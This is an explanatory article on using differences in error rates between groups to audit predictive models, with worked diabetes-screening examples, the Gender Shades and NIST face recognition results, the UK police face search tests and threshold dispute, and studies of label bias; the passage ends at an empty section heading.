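# Using differences in prediction error between groups to find whom a model treats unequally

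## What an error gap is and what it is taken to show

An error gap is the difference between two groups of people in a specified error rate of the same predictive model. Such models predict something about a person that is not yet known or has not been checked, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether two photographs show the same face. A model can do this well on average and still do it badly for some people. To detect this, auditors usually split the test data by race, sex, age or some other category and report the model's performance for each group separately, a method called disaggregated evaluation.

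A model trained without race or sex can still infer them from other data, so checking whether it has access to these attributes is not enough. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Visits to a single website reveal almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history reveals a good deal. Disaggregated evaluations therefore examine a model's outputs and compare its errors across groups. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) credit such evaluations with uncovering a number of disparities, and argue that the results must be interpreted in light of how the evaluation was designed.

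In most of this work, a group is a category that has been a basis for unjustified treatment in the past. United States law lists several, including race, sex, religion and disability. Auditors can also combine categories, for example by treating darker-skinned women as a separate group.

### A small worked example

Suppose a health service runs a model over the records of 2,000 people, half in group G and half in group H, to find those with undiagnosed diabetes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives each person a score of either 60 percent or 10 percent. The service calls in everyone who scores above a threshold of 50 percent. A score above the threshold counts as a positive prediction.

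For the audit, all 2,000 people take a blood test, whatever their score. The auditor compares each prediction with the recorded result, called the reference label, to mark it right or wrong. These labels divide each group into two classes, people with diabetes and people without.

| | G, diabetes | G, no diabetes | H, diabetes | H, no diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 60 percent) | 240 | 160 | 120 | 80 |
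| Not flagged (score 10 percent) | 60 | 540 | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 200 | 800 |

Statisticians call a table of this kind a confusion matrix. All the usual rates are fractions computed from its cells, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

| Rate | What it divides | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with diabetes, by everyone | 300/1,000 = 30% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Overall error | wrong predictions, by everyone | 220/1,000 = 22% | 160/1,000 = 16% |
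| True positive rate | flagged people with diabetes, by all people with diabetes | 240/300 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | flagged people without diabetes, by all people without diabetes | 160/700 = 23% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Precision | flagged people with diabetes, by all flagged people | 240/400 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |

(Medical papers call the true positive rate sensitivity, and they usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

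An evaluation of both groups together would report an error of 19 percent. When the groups are measured separately, G's overall error is six points higher than H's, and its false positive rate is thirteen points higher. However, the model misses 40 percent of the people with diabetes in H and only 20 percent in G. Precision is the same in both groups, since an equal share of the people the service calls in turn out to have the disease. The statement that "the model makes more errors on G" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the error rate.

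### Separation and sufficiency

Most of these comparisons are based on two formal criteria. In the notation used here, Y is the outcome, A is the group, R is the score, and Ŷ is the yes-or-no prediction obtained by applying the threshold to R. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

Separation is the condition R ⊥ A | Y: the score is independent of the group, given the outcome. Once we know whether a person has diabetes, learning their group should tell us nothing further about their score. For a yes-or-no prediction this comes down to two equalities,

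P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = G) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = H)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = G) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = H)

which is to say equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Many papers call this pair equalized odds. The diabetes model violates both.

Sufficiency turns the condition round: Y ⊥ A | R, the outcome is independent of the group, given the score. In full, for every score r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = G) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = H)

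The diabetes model satisfies sufficiency. Among people who score 60 percent, 240 out of 400 in G and 120 out of 200 in H have the disease. Among those who score 10 percent, 60 out of 600 in G and 80 out of 800 in H have it. The model is also calibrated within groups, meaning that in each group the share of people who have the disease matches the score. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency and is only slightly stronger. If the model gave a score of 40 percent to everyone in both groups who now scores 60 percent, it would still satisfy sufficiency but would no longer be calibrated. Relabeling those scores as 60 percent would fix this.

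So the same model passes one criterion and fails the other. More of G's members, both healthy and sick, score 60 percent, which is enough to raise both of G's rates without changing what each score means. The long dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, was about this conflict between the criteria.

Counting errors within each outcome class tests for separation. Choosing separation over sufficiency matters because ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency without anyone aiming for it, provided the model can tell the groups apart from its inputs. In an example from *Classification*, a standard model that predicts income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida was very nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups, and for men and women, with no adjustment for fairness. An auditor who looked only at calibration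 would have found almost no difference between these groups, whatever their error rates were.

### From more errors to unfair treatment

When a model makes more errors in group G, people infer that it serves G worse, and from this that whoever uses it treats G unfairly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe this as the working assumption of a large body of research, much of it in health care. These studies treat a difference between groups in accuracy, sensitivity or calibration as evidence of a fairness violation.

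Neither "therefore" follows from the arithmetic alone. Between them they need five assumptions:

1. The reference labels are correct.
2. The people in the test data are representative of the people on whom somebody will use the model.
3. Each group, and each class within it, contains enough people to rule out chance.
4. The auditor knows correctly who belongs to which group.
5. The groups are alike in everything else that affects error.

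Wrong labels or a skewed sample make the measured error rates inaccurate. If the blood test missed more cases in H than in G, the 60 percent in the table above would be calculated from the wrong set of people. If the groups' circumstances differ, the error rates are still accurate, but it is a mistake to attribute the whole gap to the model.

Pfohl and colleagues' argument centres on this last possibility. They argue that even if a hospital had a large and representative dataset, good labels and a model that got as much out of the data as anyone could, performance would still generally differ between groups, because disparities in people's lives give the groups different distributions of illness and of the measurements that predict it. An error gap can therefore appear without any fault in the model. They also warn that where the data misrepresent the population, a model can look accurate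 on the observed records but be systematically wrong about one group in practice, and nobody can detect this from those records without some knowledge of how the bias arose.

*Classification* gives arguments for and against comparing error rates in audits. The main objection is that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor (the one that outputs the true probability of the outcome given the features it has) will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal means doing worse for some group than necessary. A second objection is that the label may record past injustice, and equal error rates measured against a bad label are worth little. On the other side, error rates show whom the mistakes harm, which matters if those people are already badly off. Publishing the rates by group also gives developers a reason to collect better data. And if a group's errors stay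 high despite every effort to reduce them, that is a reason to ask whether anyone should use a model for that purpose at all.

I think these positions conflict only when someone treats a gap as proof of unequal treatment rather than as a reason to investigate.

Even a sound error count does not show how much harm each error does. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on how the policy built around a model affects people, and is not an inherent property of the model. In the diabetes example, a false positive leads to an unnecessary blood test, while a missed case may leave the disease untreated for years. Given that difference in harm, H is plausibly the worse-served group, although G has more errors.

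### Where the method came from, and face recognition in 2026

The best-known early audit of this kind is now history. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each face. The programs, as they stood in spring 2017, misclassified these shares:

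| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but accounted for at least 61 percent of each program's errors. Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone would have hidden this concentration.

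Buolamwini and Gebru label these figures as one minus precision, but they add up to the overall error only if they are the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong. The 96.5 percent they report as Microsoft's true positive rate for women is in fact its precision, the share of faces labelled female that belonged to women. The mix-up doesn't change the finding, but it shows how easy it is to confuse the two rates.

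The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have explained the gap in errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where lighter and darker members of parliament had similar portraits. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women there and nobody else, so picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the zero error rate for lighter women rests on only about 27 faces. The result also does not establish that skin colour is the cause, because darker skin may go along with differences in facial geometry or with ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training data.

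The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of programs that recognise whose face is in a photograph, which is a different task from guessing a person's sex. A false match occurs when a program mistakes two different people for the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. In 2019 NIST reported higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, with large variation between algorithms.

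The gaps persist. In *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, Grother (2026) gives results for a March 2023 algorithm with the same threshold for everybody. It falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities also persist in NIST's latest results.

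The two kinds of error seem to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting under-exposes dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False match gaps appear even with excellent pictures, and one possible reason is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the group. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

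When an algorithm searches for one face in a large gallery, the error gap can also depend on how many people from each group are in the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, highlights a result in which East Asian women who are not in the gallery set off false alarms about 200 times as often as European women. (NIST prefers the term "demographic differential" to "bias" for such a finding.) But the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, and more entries mean more chances of a false match. Grother gives a rough rule that the false alarm rate equals the number of entries times the false match rate per comparison. If most false matches fall within a person's own sex and region, the make-up of the gallery accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a factor of about 60. This estimate is crude,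 since some people have several photographs in the gallery and some algorithms do not follow the rule. NIST also highlights a result on the same gallery in which no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women, so the task evidently does not produce a 200-fold gap with every algorithm.

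## Choosing which errors to compare

NIST's 200-fold gap in false alarms fell to about 60-fold after adjustment for how many faces each group had in the gallery. The choice of what to count can change an error gap just as much, and sometimes it determines which group fares worst. Before counting errors, an auditor has to choose which groups to compare, which error to count and at what threshold, and then work out whom that error harms.

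Barocas and colleagues want auditors to document these choices and the reasons for them. They also point out that some design choices affect people, including those whose data the auditor uses. Many audits report each group's accuracy, and so choose which errors to compare by default.

### Why errors need splitting by class

Suppose a model screens for an illness that affects 10 percent of group J and 40 percent of group K. In both groups it detects 60 percent of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of the people who are well (its specificity). For 1,000 people from each group, the errors come to this:

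| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 400 |
| of whom the model misses | 40 | 160 |
| People who are well | 900 | 600 |
| of whom the model falsely flags | 45 | 30 |
| All errors | 85 (8.5%) | 190 (19%) |

K's overall error is more than twice J's, yet an ill person has the same chance of a miss in either group, and a healthy person has the same chance of a false alarm. The difference comes from the mix of classes. Ill people are harder for this model than healthy people, and K has more of them. If b is the base rate,

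overall error = b × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

which works out here as 0.05 + 0.35b. Every ten points on the base rate add three and a half points of error.

Judged by precision, the model instead looks worse for J. In J it flags 105 people, of whom 60 are ill, a precision of 57 percent. In K it flags 270, of whom 240 are ill, a precision of 89 percent. So, with correct arithmetic, one auditor could report that the model is worse for K, another that it is worse for J, and a third, who counts errors within each class, that the error rates are equal.

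Equal overall error rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two groups, J and K, are ill. In J the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent, so among 1,000 people it misses 20 who are ill and falsely flags 80 who are not. In K its sensitivity is 60 percent and its specificity is 97.5 percent, so among 1,000 people it misses 80 and falsely flags 20. The model makes 100 errors in each group, but it misses four times as many ill people in K as in J.

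Comparing overall error therefore assumes that the groups have the same mix of classes. An auditor can check how much this assumption matters by recalculating both groups' overall error at one shared base rate. At 25 percent, the first model's error is 13.75 percent in both J and K, so the gap disappears. Splitting error by class doesn't remove every effect of unequal risk, because a group with more borderline cases can have a higher false positive rate even under a model with no fault.

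### Why the rarer class draws more errors

When errors are split by class, one class usually has a much higher error rate than the other. In *Learning When Training Data Are Costly* (2003), Weiss and Provost trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, on 26 datasets. The trees misclassified members of the rarer class much more often than members of the more common one.

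A model trained to make as few errors as possible predicts the more common outcome for cases it can't distinguish. If 100 patients have the same ambiguous test result and 30 of them are ill, calling them all healthy produces 30 errors, while calling them all ill produces 70. The model therefore calls them all healthy, missing every ill patient and making no errors on the healthy ones.

The other reason is a shortage of examples. Suppose 2 percent of the people in 10,000 training records are ill and 5 percent belong to a certain minority. If the illness is equally common in the minority, only about ten records describe an ill member of it. A model can't learn much from ten people about how the illness appears in that group.

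Ordinary training thus tends to produce a higher error rate for ill people than for healthy people, and this difference on its own is no reason to suspect that the model treats any social group unequally. The relevant comparison is between members of the same class in different groups, such as ill people in J and ill people in K. The shortage of examples may well explain a gap there too, but that explanation does not help the people whom the model misses.

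### Reading the direction of the errors

A confusion matrix also shows how often a model gives each wrong answer. Suppose a program sorts chest X-rays into urgent, follow-up and clear, and an auditor looks at 100 truly urgent cases from each group.

| Truly urgent cases | Read as urgent | Read as follow-up | Read as clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group J | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Group K | 80 | 5 | 15 |

The error rate is 20 percent in both groups, but most of the misclassified patients in J still get another appointment, while most of those in K go home. The error rate alone does not show this difference, so it is worth keeping a full confusion matrix for each group, with a row for every true class and a column for every prediction.

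With two classes, every error is either a miss or a false positive, and comparing both helps to diagnose a gap between groups. If one group has fewer misses and more false positives than another, the model tends to give its members higher scores, whichever class they are in, as the diabetes model did with group G. If a group has more of both errors, the model is worse at distinguishing the classes within that group, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

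### The test of the UK police database

All of these choices come up in a recent test of the face search software that police use with the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 searches a month, typically starting from an image of an unknown suspect from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software compares the image with the database photographs and returns a list of candidates, which a trained operator examines.

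The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm, which was made by Cognitec. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes a test using photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some of the photographs were custody-style portraits, and the rest were selfies and ordinary pictures taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory mixed the volunteers' reference portraits with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

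The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database, to measure how often the algorithm found them (the true positive rate). It ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's portrait removed, so that any candidate returned was the wrong person, to measure the false positive rate. When the software could not process a photograph, the laboratory counted the search as returning nobody. Dropping such searches would make the algorithm look more accurate for any group whose photographs it often fails to process, though here this affected only one search with a true match.

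The volunteers chose their own ethnic category. The laboratory used the three ethnic groups that are largest in the population and in arrest records. This makes sense for a police system, but the laboratory gives no separate rates for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

With no similarity threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so an audit had almost no errors to compare. But the software then also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is not in the database. Police can shorten these lists by requiring a minimum similarity score, and error rates then differ between groups. A true positive here means that the right portrait was among the top two candidates and above the threshold.

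| Person in the search image | True positive rate at 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
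| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm makes no false matches, and it misses Black men most often, at 17 percent. At 0.8, it misses almost nobody, but Black women have the highest false match rate, at 9.9 percent. Two auditors, one testing only at 0.9 and the other only at 0.8, would therefore name different groups as the worst served, even though both had accurate figures.

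The choice of groups matters as much. At 0.8 the false positive rate for all Black volunteers is 5.5 percent, not far above the 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers, but it combines 9.9 percent for Black women with 0.4 percent for Black men. Splitting by sex alone gives 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men, which hides the higher rate among Asian men than Asian women, though there are too few Asian volunteers to be sure of that order. Dividing people into smaller groups also makes each rate less certain. There are only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, and the seven-point difference in their miss rates at 0.9 falls just short of the usual test of statistical significance.

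The figures for Black women fit the pattern of scores that run high. At 0.8, they have slightly fewer misses than white women and far more false matches, which suggests that the algorithm rates Black women's faces as too similar to one another. The problem seems different for Black men, who more often than white men score below 0.9 against their own portrait and above 0.7 against a stranger's. This looks more like the algorithm is worse at telling Black men apart, though at 0.8 Black and white men have almost the same rate of misses.

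It also matters whether the auditor divides the rates or subtracts them. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women's false positive rate is about 100 times that of white women, and the gap is just under ten percentage points. At 0.7, the rate is only about five times as high, but the gap is 57 points. Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio but adds false matches for everybody, most of all for Black women, so the ratio means little without the underlying rates.

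### Who bears a false match

The table groups searches by the person in the search image, but a false match seldom harms that person. When police search for an unknown suspect from old footage, a false match harms the person in the database whose photograph appears on the list and who may become a suspect. The rates still give some indication of who is at risk, because most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search image, but they don't account for how often police search for people of each group.

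The National Physical Laboratory examined this by reweighting its searches. It first gave every group an equal number and then matched the mix to police arrests in England and Wales. These are the groups to which the top wrong candidates belonged:

| Wrong candidate | Equal mix, no threshold | Equal mix, threshold 0.7 | Arrest mix, no threshold | Arrest mix, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 17% | 20% | 4% | 4% |
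| Asian men | 19% | 19% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 20% | 37% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 15% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 17% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 13% | 4% | 47% | 29% |

With an equal mix of people searched for and no threshold, the shares are fairly even. A threshold of 0.7 raises Black women's share to 37 percent. Changing the mix to match arrests lowers their share to 9 percent and makes white men the largest group, because white men account for 69 percent of the arrests. The laboratory concludes that the mix can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

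That is a fair reading of the table, but it doesn't make the bias small. Black women account for 1 percent of the arrests but 9 percent of the wrong candidates, which is about nine times what you would expect from their share of the arrests alone.

The same arithmetic at a threshold of 0.8 shows that the group with the highest error rate need not have the most errors. If 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database were split among groups in the same proportions as arrests, about 100 would be for Black women, and at an error rate of 9.9 percent, about 10 of those would return a false match. About 720 would be for Asian men, and at 5.3 percent, 38 would return a false match. The roughly 860 searches for Black men would return three or four.

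The laboratory's database was balanced and the real one is presumably not, but for the risk to each person this matters less than it might seem. If matches stay within a group and false matches are rare, then

false matches falling on a group ≈ searches for that group × its photographs in the database × its false match rate per comparison

Dividing by the number of photographs gives the risk per photograph, which depends on how often police search for people of that group and how easily the algorithm confuses them, but not on the size of the group. This risk doesn't include the chance of being in the database at all. Black people make up about 10 percent of the arrests in the laboratory's figures and 4 percent of the population of England and Wales, so a Black resident is more likely to be in the database.

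When an officer photographs someone in the street and immediately searches for a match, an error can harm that person too, since a false match may prolong the encounter. The choice of whom to photograph therefore directly affects who is at risk. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports, using figures published by the Guardian, that ethnic minorities were 24 percent of the people South Wales officers chose for such scans in 2025. They make up about 7 percent of the area's population and 11 percent of its arrests. Even if the algorithm's false match rate were the same for every group, a minority resident would be about four times as likely as a white resident to be falsely matched.

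### The dispute over the threshold

The police knew about the false matches more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Mark Wilding of Liberty Investigates and Daniel Boffey of the Guardian report, from documents they obtained, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned any potential match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

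In the council's documents, the forces say that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database later defended the reversal as a decision to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

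The disagreement depends partly on how many of the lost leads were any good, which neither side has established. The share of searches with a potential match counts both correct and incorrect candidates, so a fall in it could mean fewer criminals found or fewer innocent people listed.

The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate of how often police searches returned only strangers. On the laboratory's photographs, a threshold of 0.9 keeps 91.9 percent of true matches and lets no false ones through. If police searches behaved the same way, and the raised threshold was close to 0.9, then the 14 percent were all genuine, and the person sought was in the database in about 15 of every 100 searches. On those assumptions, about 41 of the 56 searches in every 100 that used to return somebody returned only strangers.

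That estimate may be far too harsh on the police. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while CCTV stills often are not. A poor image can lower the score of a true match, so the higher threshold may also have discarded many correct identifications. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. Forces could find out by taking the searches that returned no candidates at the higher threshold and checking how often the right person had been listed at the lower one.

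The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office's summary states that at the operational setting the algorithm finds over 99 percent of the people in the database. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm found 99.0 percent at a threshold of 0.8 and a smaller share at every higher threshold. If the summary relies on that test, police are using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or no threshold, and the relevant false positive rates are in the right-hand columns of the table.

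The delay drew criticism from outside the police. Ministers knew of the bias from October 2024, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard of it only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called this disappointing.

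### The Home Office's reply and the inspection

The Home Office replied that a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and officers must seek other evidence before acting. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the department bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

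The laboratory tested the new algorithm, made by Idemia, on the same volunteers and background photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and falsely matched nobody, so there was no gap in error rates between groups at those thresholds.

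Gaps between groups appear outside that range. At a much higher threshold, the new algorithm finds 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women, whereas the old algorithm at 0.9 found a larger share of the women. At a lower threshold, the new algorithm's false positive rate is 8.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8 percent for those over 41. Both algorithms were tested on the same photographs, so the old pattern of misses cannot be a fixed property of the volunteers' faces.

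The new algorithm is clearly better, but its perfect score means that the test was too easy to reveal where it fails. Blurred or badly lit images would lower the scores of true matches and might narrow or eliminate the range of safe thresholds. Only a test on images like those the police submit would show whether the algorithm still treats the groups equally.

The laboratory did not test how well the manual checks protect people. It counted the candidates that the software returned, but the error that matters most to a person in the database is a wrongful investigation, which also depends on the officers. The council's documents record no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. That count includes only cases that forces recognised and reported, and Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

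Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of findings that His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some acted on matches without enough corroboration, and in a small number of cases officers relied on them too heavily. Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

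These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's reply, because the reply relied on checks that officers do not always carry out. They don't include the rate of wrongful investigations for each group, which an auditor would need to compare outcomes. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people who should not be in the database are exposed to false matches.

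CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by a company that sells face comparison software, says that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 percent of them returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,300 searches a month, close to the 25,000 that the Home Office gives for the national database. If most of the searches were of that database, the higher threshold was evidently not in force for most of the year, since only 14 percent of searches returned a possible match under it.

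The inspectors attributed part of the problem to the lack of comprehensive legal rules for the technology. The government had announced a week earlier, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), that it intends to legislate and to create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. A standard for error gaps will need to specify a maximum gap, a threshold and the kind of image, since the old algorithm shows no gap in false matches at a threshold of 0.9 but a gap of nearly ten points at 0.8.

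## Checking the labels and the sample the errors are counted on

When the National Physical Laboratory tested the police software, it knew who each of its 401 volunteers was, so it could tell whether a search had found the right person. Auditors seldom have labels that reliable. In medicine, the label is often one doctor's opinion, or a computer program's reading of a doctor's report. Researchers call it label bias when labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. It can lead an auditor to find a gap that does not exist, miss a real one, or get the direction of a gap wrong.

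### A model that copies the doctors' mistakes

Suppose groups J and K each contain 1,000 people, 200 of whom have an illness. Doctors diagnosed all 200 in J but only 140 in K, and recorded the other 60 as healthy. A developer trains a model on records like these, and an auditor tests it on more records from the same hospital. In both groups, the model flags 90 percent of the people recorded as ill and 5 percent of those recorded as healthy.

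| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | 200 | 140 |
| of whom the model flags | 180 (90%) | 126 (90%) |
| Recorded as healthy | 800 | 860 |
| of whom the model flags | 40 (5%) | 43 (5%) |
| Actually ill | 200 | 200 |
| of whom the model flags | 180 (90%) | 129 (64.5%) |

The auditor can see only the first four rows, which show no gap in either rate. The last row is based on the assumption that the model flags the 60 undiagnosed people at the same rate as everyone else recorded as healthy, so it flags three of them. Under that assumption, the model misses 71 ill people in K and 20 in J.

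Suppose a second developer builds a model that flags 90 percent of the people who are actually ill and 5 percent of those who are actually healthy, in both groups. It flags 54 of the 60 undiagnosed people in K, and the auditor counts them as false positives. K's measured false positive rate is therefore 94 out of 860, or 11 percent, compared with 5 percent in J. An auditor who trusted the records would object to this model, even though it flags most of the people the doctors missed, and would approve the one that copies the doctors' mistakes.

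Both models have a measured true positive rate of 90 percent in K, but only the second model's rate is accurate. The measured rate is accurate when the model is as likely to flag ill people whom the doctors missed as ill people whom they diagnosed. A model trained on the same doctors' records may well not meet this condition.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved a related result for decision rules trained on biased records. They assumed that an earlier decision maker was equally likely to recognise any qualified member of a disadvantaged group as qualified, whatever that person's score. Under this assumption, a rule that equalises true positive rates on the biased records also equalises the real true positive rates, but equalising false positive rates on those records generally doesn't equalise the real ones.

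An auditor who suspects missed diagnoses can work out how much they would matter. Liao and Naghizadeh credit Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) with a framework for this kind of sensitivity analysis. Suppose the auditor in the example believes that doctors missed 60 ill people in K but doesn't know which ones. The first model flagged 43 people recorded as healthy, so it caught at most 43 of the 60 and possibly none. Its true positive rate in K must then lie between 63 and 84.5 percent, which is below J's 90 percent. If the doctors had missed only 10 people, the range would be 84 to 91 percent, and the auditor could no longer be sure of a gap.

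Label errors can distort a comparison even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent in both groups, and a clerk reverses a random 10 percent of the labels. If 10 percent of J and 40 percent of K are ill, the measured true positive rates are 47.5 percent in J and 78 percent in K. The rate drops so far in J because half of the people recorded as ill there are healthy, and the model correctly doesn't flag most of them.

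In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30 percent of the test labels in real datasets, including records of income, employment and credit, while leaving each model unchanged. In every dataset, the measured calibration error changed proportionately more for the smallest demographic group than for the largest. Label errors can therefore distort a comparison between groups even when the labels are equally accurate for each group.

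### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers usually measure how far bad labels distort an audit by corrupting some of the labels in a set they trust, because they need the correct labels for comparison. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, did this with 30,000 photographs of faces. The task was segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an object. They shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women and left the men's unchanged. They scored the model by dividing the area its outline shared with the label by the total area that either covered.

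With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the score gap between men and women was 11.4 points against the corrupted labels and 5.5 points against the correct ones. With three quarters shrunk, the gap against the corrupted labels fell to 10.0 points, while the gap against the correct labels about tripled, to 17.0. An auditor who saw only the corrupted labels would have reported a small improvement. The model had probably learned to draw women's outlines too small, so its outlines matched more of the corrupted labels.

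When half of the women's outlines were enlarged, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap only 1.7. Parikh and colleagues write that shrinking half of them made the measured gap too small, but in their own figures it was again too large, at 11.4 points against a true gap of 5.5. The measured gap was too small when 75 percent of the outlines were shrunk. An auditor therefore can't correct for label bias by assuming that it always overstates a gap or always understates one.

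The same researchers tried to detect the corruption without using the correct labels. They trained a model on four fifths of the images, had it predict the rest, and repeated this until every image had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it. They then counted the pixels where a confident prediction differed from the label. As a share of the outlined area, suspected errors for women rose from 3.1 percent with no corruption to 15.0 percent with half of the outlines shrunk, while those for men stayed near 3 percent. The method also recovered the direction of the errors, but the signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the labels.

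On real photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin before anyone had altered a label. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less carefully, or those lesions may just be harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues treat such results as a warning and say a small set of verified labels gives more direct confirmation.

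### Labels made by another model

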